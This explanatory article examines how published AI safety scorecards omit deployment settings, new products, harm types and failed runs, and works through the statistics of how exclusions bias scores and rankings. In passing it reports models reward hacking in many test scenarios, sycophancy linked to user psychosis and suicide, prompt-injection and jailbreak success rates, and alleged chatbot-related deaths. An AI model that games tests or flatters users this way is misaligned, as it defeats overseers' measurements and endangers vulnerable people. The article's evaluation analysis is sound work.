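# Should published AI safety scorecards exclude hard deployment settings and new products?

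## What is an AI safety scorecard, and how do cases drop out of it?

An AI safety scorecard is a published safety rating of AI companies, models or products. It condenses many observations, such as test results, policy documents and incident reports, into a grade, percentage or rank. Some scorecards come from non-profits, such as the Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades. Others come from benchmark consortia, in which firms and universities agree on a common test, or benchmark. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the chatbot test of one such consortium, MLCommons. Commercial evaluators test systems for paying clients. Developers also report on their own models in system cards, but according to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on safety controls for generative AI, these cards cover different systems, tests and settings and so do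 not measure one company against another.

Many people who rely on these ratings are not specialists, and the publishers plan for that. Ghosh and colleagues want a single top-level grade so that a non-technical reader can decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also hopes that visible, comparable grades will put reputational pressure on the rated companies. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the grades do not certify how a model performs in production, and advises them to ask vendors for current test results as well. A buyer who looks only at the grade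 relies on the publisher's decisions about what to count, usually without knowing about them.

### Company, model or product

An AI safety scorecard can rate a company's practices, a model or a deployed product. A rating of a company covers practices such as its written safety policies, use of outside testers and protection of whistleblowers, and the evidence is mostly documents. A rating of a model covers the trained system itself, which the evaluator usually queries through a programming interface (an API). A rating of a deployed product covers the model in use, together with its filters, standing instructions, tools, interface and users.

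Most testing evaluates only the model. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes the usual method as testing isolated prompts and replies, without considering the interface or who is asking and why. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) adds that benchmarks tend to study only one access layer, which end users generally do not use, so an organisation cannot tell from the score whether the safety mechanisms work the same way for its own users.

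The choice of what to score can reverse a ranking. *RAIL Guard* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents (models that act through software tools), compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its successor, GPT-5.3. The newer model produced less unsafe written content (9.4% against 17.0%) but made more unsafe tool calls, which can change files or move money (16.8% against 8.0%). A safeguard's effect also depends on the model, so a product's safety can't be calculated by adding the safeguard's effect to the model's score. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with a safeguard that checked only text, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little from that safeguard and needed a check before each action.

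In practice, scorecards mix assessments of companies, models and systems. The Future of Life Institute bases its company grades partly on model benchmarks, and Ghosh and colleagues note that some of the systems they accessed through an API may have had extra safeguards added by the developer.

### Score, population and coverage

The *headline score* is the overall figure or grade that most readers see and quote. The *target population* is all the products, settings, users and requests that readers take the headline score to describe. This definition depends on readers' interpretation because a publisher can state a narrow scope in the methodology and still print a grade that appears to cover the whole company.

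Statisticians at NIST make a related distinction in *New Report* (2026) between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The two need different calculations, and two models can differ significantly on the first measure without differing significantly on the second. But even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population that a test's authors imagined and the population that receives the system.

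An *omitted case* is a member of the target population that is not included in the headline score, for any reason. An *exclusion rule* is a stated rule that keeps certain cases out. *Coverage* is the share of the target population included in the headline score.

A scorecard's coverage depends on the unit used to measure it. The AILuminate test has 1,000 prompts for each of twelve hazards, so self-harm makes up a twelfth of it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes estimates of real use from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, where about one query in 2,000 involves self-harm and about one in 17 involves sexual content. Leaving out self-harm would therefore remove a twelfth of the test's prompts and almost none of the real queries, but quite possibly the most serious cases.

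### Six levels at which a case can drop out

A scorecard's publisher first chooses which companies to rate, often by how capable their models are, and a developer it leaves out gets no grade. Readers may not notice the omission, or may take the developer's absence from the bottom of the table as a good sign.

After choosing a company, the scorecard's publisher chooses which of its products to rate. A large developer runs several models, apps and features, and a scorecard commonly rates one flagship. Cut-off dates can also exclude products. The Future of Life Institute, for example, stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition on 3 June 2026. Here, a *new product* is a model, feature or service too recent to have the evidence that the scorecard normally requires.

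A scorecard may include a product but test only some of its uses. AILuminate's first version, for example, tests single replies to single prompts in American English. A *hard deployment setting* is a use in which safe behaviour is harder to achieve or measure because of the users, the language, the length of use, the tools or the stakes. One example is a chatbot that talks for weeks with a person in crisis.

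Scorecards can also leave out types of harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks that their designers defined beforehand, with fixed triggers. Only 72 (34%) state which risks they don't cover. Some omissions have a sensible reason. Ghosh and colleagues let users of their standard switch off "contextual" hazards such as sexual content, because the same output may be wanted in one application and unacceptable in another aimed at children.

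The next cases to drop out are single test items or whole blocks of them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of fifty-six benchmarks, dropped three benchmarks because they lacked a licence, others because they had become "saturated" (scores no longer separated one model from another), and a few because models did not keep to the answer format. Removing items does not always raise scores, since dropping an item that nearly every model passes lowers the average.

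Finally, cases can drop out at the level of a single run, which is one attempt by one system at one item. Calls time out, connections fail, and replies come back in a form that the grading software cannot read. Benchmark designers disagree about how to score these runs. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, excludes calls that return nothing from every score and reports them separately. *InclusionMed* (2026), another medical benchmark, counts timeouts and runs that are still invalid after retries as failures. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed common format for benchmarks, stores a failed run as a blank to distinguish it from a genuine zero, but counts it as zero in the average. *JMed48k* (2026), built from Japanese licensing exams, marks refusals as wrong, along with errors and missing replies, so that a model cannot raise its accuracy by abstaining on difficult questions.

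Those four benchmarks mainly test whether an answer is right. In a safety test, however, a refusal is often the correct response to a dangerous request, and an empty reply harms nobody. A carelessly written scoring script could therefore record a broken connection as good behaviour.

### Deliberate exclusion and missing data

A case can drop out at any of these levels because the publisher could have counted it but chose not to (deliberate exclusion), or because the publisher meant to count it but could not (missing data). Data can be missing because the company gave no access or left a survey unanswered, or because the run failed. In the Future of Life Institute's summer edition, for example, four of the nine companies did not return the survey, and the entry for Meta's model Muse Spark reads "Not available" on all four sets of safety benchmarks.

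Readers can examine an exclusion rule, dispute it and check that the publisher applied it evenly. Missing data, by contrast, tends to fall unevenly, and the rated company sometimes controls it by declining to fill in a form. There is also less reason to think that the missing cases resemble the rest. *JudgeSense* (2026) examined AI models that grade other models' answers and found that one declined to judge a quarter of the items in one task, while another, given identical prompts, declined none. The paper concludes that the missing verdicts are "not missing at random", a statistical term for gaps that are related to what is being measured.

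It can be hard to tell whether a case was dropped because of a technical accident or an exclusion rule. If a publisher's policy is to drop every timeout, timeouts fall under both, and without a written policy readers have to guess. Dropping a result can change a score considerably. In one row of the Future of Life Institute's index, Google's model scores 0.00 on one of five component tests but has an average of 0.87. That average matches the other four tests alone; including the zero would lower it to about 0.70. The zero looks more like a failed run than a real result, in which case leaving it out was probably right, but the printed row isn't enough to confirm this.

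### An invented example

Suppose that a publisher plans 1,000 test cases for one company, spread over its products and their uses.

| Step | Cases | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 1,000 | |
| Belong to a product launched after the cut-off date | −200 | Exclusion rule |
| Belong to a setting that the rules leave out | −120 | Exclusion rule |
| End in technical errors | −60 | Missing data |
| Counted | 620 | |
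| Safe, among those counted | 589 | |

The scorecard shows "95% safe" because 589 of the 620 cases it covers were safe. The plan had 1,000 cases, so coverage is 62%, and only 589 of the planned cases, or 58.9%, are known to be safe.

The true rate would be 58.9% only if all 380 omitted cases had gone wrong, and nobody has grounds to believe that. The 95% is accurate for the 620 included cases, but readers take it as describing the company as a whole, and they can't tell from the figure that the other 380 cases exist.

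The score depends on how the publisher treats the 60 errors, even though the company's behaviour is the same in each case. Leaving them out gives a score of 95.0%. Counting them as failures, as *InclusionMed* does, gives 589 out of 680, or 86.6%. Counting them as safe because no harmful text appeared gives 649 out of 680, or 95.4%.

The publisher also chooses which 1,000 cases to plan. If it never thought of testing in Hindi, the plan includes no Hindi cases, so none count as omitted and the coverage figure of 62% is too high.

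### Fair comparison or flattering omission

There is a respectable argument for leaving some cases out of a scorecard, because a narrower score may be more meaningful. A comparison between companies is fair only if they take roughly the same tests, and a company that has just launched a service for teenagers would otherwise be tested on cases that its rivals are not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies, says that evaluators must score every model's outputs by the same criteria, and accepts that they must weigh thoroughness against cost. A handful of cases from a three-week-old product gives an unstable estimate, and a dropped connection gives no information about safety.

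The objection is that harm may be most likely in the cases that are hard to measure. The same guide warns that automated grading pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates harm, and lists self-harm and wrongful deaths among the things standard tests miss. Ghosh and colleagues write that expert attackers, whom their test leaves out, would get substantially more unsafe replies than it records. In a preliminary study for their project, the firm PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacking prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. This early work on deliberate attacks tells us little about ordinary users in difficult circumstances, but it shows that results for an omitted case can differ greatly from those for a counted one.

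Much of the disagreement is about whether the omitted cases resemble the counted ones. In the invented example, 31 of the 620 counted cases were unsafe, or 5%. If the omitted 380 failed at the same rate, there would be 19 more unsafe cases, and "95% safe" would be true of all 1,000. A defender of exclusion can reply that the score was never presented as covering the other 380. That reply is statistically fair, but it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to buy the new product.

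## What do the scorecards published today leave out?

At the end of 2026, readers could compare AI developers on safety using at least six scorecards. The Future of Life Institute grades companies. Artificial Analysis (a benchmarking firm), MLCommons, Gray Swan (a security company), Stanford University's HELM project and the non-profit FAR.AI test models. None of the six rates finished products, such as a homework helper for children or a companion app that remembers months of conversation. Products affect the scores only through the models inside them, or through news reports when something has gone wrong.

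### How publishers arrive at a headline score

The Future of Life Institute has seven experts review evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and give letter grades for the domains they know best. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains, so Existential Safety, with four indicators, counts as much as Information Sharing, with ten. Reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain as they see fit, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much any one indicator counted, or how a grade would change without it. The four collections of model benchmarks all belong to the Current Harms domain, which has five other indicators, so test results account for less than a sixth of a company's overall score.

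Artificial Analysis' Safety Index gives each model a single score. According to *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index's launch article, the score draws on five evaluations and combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

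Combining the two shares hides which kind of error a model makes. Suppose the average counted refusals of harmful requests double. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refused 75% and answered 90%. A school might prefer the stricter model and a toxicology laboratory the more permissive one. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis adapted for its index, reports the two kinds of error separately. Scale ranks models by a risk score and prints an over-refusal score in brackets beside it.

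MLCommons's AILuminate grades systems on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing them with reference models. HELM Safety averages the results of five tests into a score between 0 and 1.

FAR.AI ranks models by how well their safeguards withstand attack. It also estimates the cost of finding a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two models above $14,200.

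### Harms that publishers leave for later

Artificial Analysis is unusually open about what its index leaves out. It developed a taxonomy of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and 24 other organisations supported the work. The taxonomy has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. It gives 15 risk types as examples, and the index covers four: offensive cyber, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The firm marks everything under data protection, human-AI interaction and bias as "future scope".

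Artificial Analysis says it left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It wanted to begin with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its partners had said these harms concerned them most. It plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

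The argument about judgment is sound when experts disagree. If they disagree about how a model should answer a political question, its score on that question mostly measures agreement with whoever wrote the marking scheme. But this doesn't explain every gap. Non-consensual sexual imagery is also marked as future scope, though hardly anyone would defend it, and so are malicious tool calls and model theft. Perhaps the firm had no suitable test ready at launch. One such gap can leave out a lot of harm. The Future of Life Institute's record of incidents cites researchers who found that xAI's Grok made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children.

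Human-AI interaction may be the most serious omission. It includes *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One of the Institute's reviewers linked sycophancy to cases of psychosis and suicide. The Safety Index covers self-harm by measuring whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a chatbot could refuse every request for a suicide method and still spend several weeks agreeing with a lonely user that nobody would miss him.

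Some of the partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and AI21, develop models, so companies with a stake in model ratings helped decide which harms came first. A buyer might reasonably want to know this, though it isn't evidence of bias.

Other publishers' scorecards have a narrower scope. FAR.AI tests only weapons-related requests and cyber misuse, using attacks it assembles from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It calls the accompanying standard "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that withstands known attacks may still fail against a new one. MLCommons scores only its twelve hazards.

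The Future of Life Institute also leaves out company practices it cannot check. It doesn't grade spending on security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it. Its indicator for dangerous-capability tests concentrates on models released to the public because companies disclose too little about how they use models internally. This leaves out the period before release, when a model may already be in wide use within the company. OpenAI told the Institute that it had deployed GPT-5.5 broadly within the company before outside testers finished their work on the model.

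### Tests of single prompts

Many of the tests behind these scorecards grade a model's reply to a single written request. AILuminate's single prompts are also artificial, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. In HELM Safety, two other AI models judge the replies in four of the five tests, and the fifth checks answers against a key. These methods are cheap and repeatable, and let a publisher put the same questions to every model, but they reveal little about conversations that go wrong gradually.

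The Future of Life Institute admits that it probably understates harm in its Current Harms domain, which one of its reviewers called "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". It lists AI-associated psychosis, the loss of independent thinking, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental costs among the harms that are hard to measure or to attribute to one company. It advises readers to treat benchmark results as a floor and intends to cover more of these harms in future editions.

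The Institute has added indicators for major safety incidents and military use. The incident record includes several lawsuits over deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's Gemini drove his son to suicide by simulating a romantic relationship. No single-prompt benchmark would have found either case. Google replied that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. If that is true, it is another reason to doubt that correct individual replies make a conversation safe.

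An incident record has gaps too. The entries for the Chinese company DeepSeek are an unsecured database and a wave of cyberattacks, and the entry for the French company Mistral is a theft of its source code. Neither company has an entry about harm to a user of its chatbot. Their products may be safer in this respect, or the companies may have fewer users and attract less attention from journalists and lawyers. The Institute gives no usage figures that would help a reader judge between these explanations.

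### Blank cells and older models in the grading sheets

The Institute publishes the grading sheets its reviewers used. The Current Harms sheets show what information the panel had when a result was missing, and missing results are handled differently from one company to another.

The Institute left cells empty where Muse Spark's benchmark results were missing and didn't substitute results for Llama 4, an older Meta model family that anyone can download. Meta's D− in this domain must rest on the other five indicators. The reviewers' published comments mention incidents involving sexual companion chatbots and a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. DeepSeek also received a D−, but with a full set of benchmark results. The scorecard doesn't indicate that the two grades are based on different evidence.

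Alibaba Cloud's Qwen model has no score for one of the six tests in a collection from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The missing test, Agent Red Teaming, measures resistance to misuse and to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Institute prints an average of 56.32 for Alibaba, which is the mean of the other five tests. Lower is better, so Alibaba appears to beat Google DeepMind, which averages 57.70 over all six. But on the five tests that both models took, Google's average is 55.62, which is better than Alibaba's. Six of the seven models that took Agent Red Teaming did worse on it than their own average, so leaving it out probably improved Alibaba's result.

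A very low score can also count for one company and not for another. The zero that the Institute apparently left out of Google's average came from BBQ, a test of social bias within HELM Safety. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on BBQ, and the Institute counted that score in Mistral's average. Without it, the average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.80. BBQ gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, so formatting may explain some of Mistral's failures too. The Institute doesn't comment on either result.

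Google's average on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that would break regulations or company policies, is lower than all four of its component scores. The average is 0.77, while the component scores range from 0.81 to 0.85. Either other results went into the average or somebody made a copying error.

The sheets also mix model versions. For xAI, the risk assessment sheet describes Grok 4.1, the benchmark sheets use Grok 4.3, and the sheets on watermarking and privacy refer to Grok 4.2. The model versions listed for Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai also vary from place to place. For Google, the Institute supplemented its evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro with a safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

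The Institute was stricter about older models when it assessed *human uplift trials*, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without an AI system. Anthropic had run such trials with Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of its rated model, and an independent laboratory had run one that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Institute describes this work in its grading sheet, but in its summary it counts only current flagships and concludes that no company had conducted a trial. Either policy is reasonable, since evidence about an old model may or may not carry over to its successor, but readers need to know which policy applies to which indicator.

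The focus on flagships also means that other models get less attention. Alibaba keeps the weights of its flagship private but has released many other Qwen models without safeguards against tampering. The grading sheet notes this under a separate indicator, but all of Alibaba's benchmark scores come from the flagship, so a business that downloads a smaller Qwen model can learn little from them.

### Companies that did not answer the survey

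In April 2026, the Institute sent all nine companies a 35-question survey on topics that public documents cover poorly, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition.

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest overall scores. Their answers may have raised their scores by giving reviewers favourable evidence that wasn't public. Answering is also one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, so not answering can lower a grade directly. Or companies with more good safety work to report may be more willing to answer. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations using the published grades, and the Institute says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety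 practice.

The survey hardly matters for most of the table, because the gaps between scores are wide. But Z.ai, the lowest-scoring company that answered, has 0.88 points, and Alibaba, the highest-scoring company that didn't, has 0.87. One reviewer could make about that much difference by moving one domain grade a single step. The order of these two companies could easily depend on the survey.

Reviewers had no common rule for handling missing evidence. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation. All three companies received an F for governance. The grading sheets also list emergency drills and other incident-response measures for Alibaba and attribute them to the company survey, but the Institute says Alibaba never returned it.

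### Mistral's objection and the treatment of open models

Mistral came last in the summer edition, its first appearance in the index. In an AFP story carried by NDTV, the company said the Institute's framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their leading models closed. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that the organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response.

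The objection has some force, because several indicators fit a company that runs its own service better than one that publishes its model's weights. One measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing safety measures through further training, which is far harder once the weights are public. But Mistral also did poorly where the form of release matters less, with the worst average of the eight tested companies on all four benchmark collections. Z.ai publishes its flagship's weights too, yet it has the highest average on AIR-Bench, at 0.94 against Mistral's 0.40. Mistral has not published a safety framework either, which a company can do even if it releases its weights.

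Last place also depends on which other companies are graded. The Institute chose companies mainly by the strength of their models and their continued investment, but it also required at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The regional rule may explain why Mistral was included. A developer with weaker models and worse safety practices would have received no grade if its region already had a representative.

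Artificial Analysis tests open and closed models under different conditions. It queries closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer applies, and runs open models on its own machines without a separate safety filter. It omits the filter because it wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and an attacker who downloads a model has no need to install one.

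The choice makes sense for this purpose, but it means the index compares a closed model with its filters to an open model without any. A hospital that rents an open model from a cloud provider with strong filters would get a safer system than the score suggests. A company that runs the same model on its own servers without adding safeguards would get roughly what Artificial Analysis tested. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, addresses the second situation in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, arguing that whoever hosts an open model will want it to behave reasonably by default.

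### Results without an overall score

Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, the same day as the Safety Index. Gray Swan developed twelve of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. These twelve cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, human-AI interaction and bias, including the three areas that Artificial Analysis postponed, but the announcement gives no results for judging how well they measure those areas. Other benchmarks cover models that act as agents, a use that refusal tests largely miss.

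The launch announcement and iAfrica's account of the results give figures for individual benchmarks but no overall score. Prompt injection attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate of any model. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a 62.8% rate of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. A combined score for Google would hide both results. Because Gray Swan publishes separate figures, it also doesn't have to decide how to weigh reward hacking against prompt injection, and a missing result can't distort a total.

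Readers and journalists will still look for a headline, and they may write a worse one than the publisher would have. For example, iAfrica's headline was that open models fared worst. Open models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking, but closed models from xAI and Google cheated in more than half of the scenarios.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and retains full editorial control. Its work with NVIDIA still deserves some attention because the tracker also rates NVIDIA's models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on prompt injection, where attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time. That result is slight evidence against favoritism, but Gray Swan lists prompt injection separately from the twelve benchmarks NVIDIA helped develop.

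### The six scorecards compared

| Scorecard | What it rates | Headline score | Main omissions | What the publisher discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index (Summer 2026) | Nine companies | Letter grade, from the average of six domains | Practices that companies keep private; harms that benchmarks miss; some test results | A section on limitations, and a row on the scorecard for survey responses |
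| Artificial Analysis, Safety Index | Models | One number that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones | Privacy, bias, manipulation, sycophancy, non-consensual sexual imagery | "Future scope" labels, with reasons for many of them |
| MLCommons, AILuminate (first version) | Models, some with the developer's safeguards | One of five grades | Sustained conversations, expert attackers, hazards outside its list | Limitations in the technical paper |
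| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Models, including their behaviour as agents | None in the launch announcement | Finished products as users meet them | Topics of the initial benchmarks |
| Stanford, HELM Safety | Models | Average of five tests, from 0 to 1 | Tool use and sustained conversations | Names of the tests and of six risk categories |
| FAR.AI, AI Security Leaderboard | Safeguards of four models | Rank, with the cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Everything except weapons and cyber misuse; new kinds of attack | A statement that its standard is a minimum |

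## How far can an exclusion move a score or a ranking?

The effect of an exclusion depends on how many cases the scorecard omits and on how differently the company performs on them. Let f stand for coverage, so that 1 − f is the share of cases omitted. The full score, which readers never see, averages the two groups of cases:

full score = f × (score on included cases) + (1 − f) × (score on omitted cases)

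The published score is simply the score on included cases. Subtracting the full score from it gives:

published score − full score = (1 − f) × (score on included cases − score on omitted cases)

Any scorecard that averages its cases can be skewed by leaving some out. If a publisher omits a tenth of the cases and the company does 20 points worse on them than on the rest, the published score is 2 points too high. If the company does better on the omitted cases, the published score is too low.

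Take two invented companies, each with coverage of 80%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, among included cases (published score) | 95% | 92% |
| Safe, among omitted cases | 60% | 85% |
| Full score | 88.0% | 90.6% |
| Published score minus full score | 7.0 points | 1.4 points |

A leads B by 3 points in the published ranking but trails by 2.6 in the full ranking, because the exclusion raises A's score by 5.6 points more than B's. A scores 35 points lower on the omitted cases than on the published ones, while B scores 7 points lower. Given that 28-point difference, the order reverses only if the omitted cases make up more than 3/28 of the total, or about 11%.

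The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets have no Agent Red Teaming result for Alibaba. By the same arithmetic, Alibaba would have fallen behind Google if it had scored above about 65 on that test, where lower is better. Google's score was about 68, calculated from its averages with and without the test.

### Bounds on the full score

A publisher usually has no results for the omitted cases, but it can still calculate a range for the full score. If every omitted case was unsafe, the full score is f × the published score, where f is the share of cases included. If every omitted case was safe, the full score is f × the published score + (1 − f). These *worst-case bounds* are 76% and 96% for A, and 73.6% and 93.6% for B.

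*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to 1989 work by the economist Charles Manski. Economists call it partial identification, because the data only narrow the unknown quantity to a range. The range is as wide as the share of missing cases, which is 20 points for both companies. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that no narrower range is valid without added information or assumptions.

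The bounds are enough for some buyers to make a decision. A buyer who requires a full score of at least 75% can accept A without knowing anything about the omitted cases, and a buyer who requires 97% can reject both companies. But a buyer who requires 90% can't tell from the bounds whether A qualifies. The bounds also show that A's headline score of 95% is only one percentage point below the highest full score it could have.

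The ranges are even less useful for ranking A and B. A's full score could be 22.4 points above B's or 17.6 points below it. When two companies have the same coverage, f, their ranges don't overlap only if the published lead is greater than (1 − f)/f of the full scale, which is 25 points at 80% coverage. A 3-point lead would be secure only if coverage were above about 97%.

A common complaint is that the bounds are too wide. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician William Cochran used them for surveys with missing data in 1953 and then abandoned them for this reason. The complaint is partly fair here, because A's lower bound of 76% assumes that a company that handled 95% of the included cases safely would fail every omitted case. The bounds give only the range of possible scores, so a reader who wants to know the likely score has to assume something about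 the omitted cases.

The usual assumption is that the omitted cases resemble the included ones. That turns A's range into a single number, 95%, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that it may also make the conclusion much less credible. *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) similarly criticizes filling gaps with artificial values, because analysts commonly generate those values from the observed data on the same assumption. A publisher would be doing this if it gave an untested product the company's average score. The company's average would be the same as if the product had been left out, but the table would no longer show a gap.

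A more modest approach is to record why each case is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) did this in a study of HIV in Malawi, where some people's status was missing because of careless data collection and others' because they had moved away. The paper treats both reasons as unrelated to HIV status, which narrows the bounds. If a quarter of A's omitted cases, or 5% of the total, were connection failures that occurred at random, the publisher could set them aside and calculate the bounds from the other 95%, which gives a range of 80.0% to 95.8%.

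This works only if the reason is unrelated to the outcome. People in Malawi may have moved because they were ill. Calls to a chatbot may time out mostly in long conversations, which may also be the most likely to go wrong.

### Why more test cases don't help

Publishers often describe the size of their tests as a reason to trust the results. A larger test does reduce random error, but it does nothing about an exclusion. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in an average taken from part of a population:

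error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the whole population, which measures how much the cases vary, and ρ is the correlation between being included and having a safe outcome. The correlation is positive if safe cases are more likely to be included, negative if they are less likely, and zero if inclusion is unrelated to safety.

The formula comes from assigning each included case a 1 and each omitted case a 0. The error in the average equals the covariance between these 1s and 0s and the outcomes, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the 1s and 0s is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

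Each outcome for company A is either safe or unsafe, so σ is √(0.88 × 0.12), or about 0.325. The middle term is √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5. Since the error is 0.07, the correlation must be 0.07/(0.5 × 0.325), or about 0.43. The same calculation gives about 0.10 for B. The formula describes the same error as the first equation, but uses a correlation instead of the gap between included and omitted cases.

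Neither equation contains the number of cases tested. Suppose A's target population has 10,000 cases and the scorecard includes 8,000. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of 8,000 is about half a point, while the error from the exclusion is seven points. If the population and the sample were both ten times larger, the margin would shrink to about 0.15 points, but the exclusion error would still be seven. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data can make people more confident in a wrong result.

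The effect of an exclusion can also be expressed as the size of the random sample that would estimate the full score equally well. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives this size as n/(N − n) × 1/ρ², where n is the number of included cases and N is the size of the population. For A it is about 22, so 22 cases drawn at random from all 10,000 would typically estimate the full score about as closely as the published score based on 8,000.

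Much smaller correlations can matter when coverage is low. Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

A publisher with money for more tests should therefore spend some of it on the omitted cases, if it can test them. Suppose it tested a random sample of 200 of A's 2,000 omitted cases and found 60% of the sample safe. Combined with the existing results, this would put A's full score at 88%, give or take about 1.4 points. Testing thousands more cases like those already included could not narrow the full score to that range.

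The correlation is easy to calculate for an invented company but usually impossible to calculate for a real one, because the calculation requires the full score. *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains that researchers studying Covid-19 surveys solved this problem by comparing the surveys' estimates with official figures for vaccine uptake. AI safety has no such official figures. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) adds that a correlation calculated from the total error also reflects measurement problems, such as badly worded questions. On a scorecard, it would reflect mistakes by the automated grader.

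### When an omission does no harm

Leaving out cases doesn't change a company's score if the company does equally well on the included and omitted cases. If cases drop out at random, the two groups should differ only slightly, by chance. A deliberate exclusion can also leave the score unchanged. If a chatbot is exactly as safe in Hindi as in English, for example, leaving out Hindi has no effect on the score, although someone has to test it in Hindi to find out.

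An exclusion can leave a ranking correct even if the omitted cases are harder than the included ones. Suppose every company scores 20 points lower on the omitted cases, and coverage is 80% for each. Every published score is then 4 points too high, but the order is correct. To defend the ranking, a supporter of exclusions only has to show that coverage is similar across companies and that the omitted cases are harder by a similar amount for all of them.

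This protection fails when coverage is unequal. If one company has 95% coverage and another has 60%, excluding cases with the same 20-point drop raises the first company's score by 1 point and the second's by 8. This is a good reason to omit the same cases for every company, but doing so doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, since A and B have equal coverage and still end up in the wrong order.

An omission distorts a score when the reason for it also affects safety. For example, a publisher might leave out conversations of more than fifty turns because they are expensive to grade, and a model's safeguards might also weaken in conversations that long. The score would then be too high, even if the publisher didn't intend to flatter anyone.

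Exclusions can hide improvements as well as failures. If A raised its safety on the omitted cases from 60% to 90%, its full score would rise from 88% to 94%, but its published score would stay at 95%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for benchmarks that have no questions in some range of difficulty. If a model improves only within that range, no amount of repeated testing on the existing questions can reliably detect the improvement.

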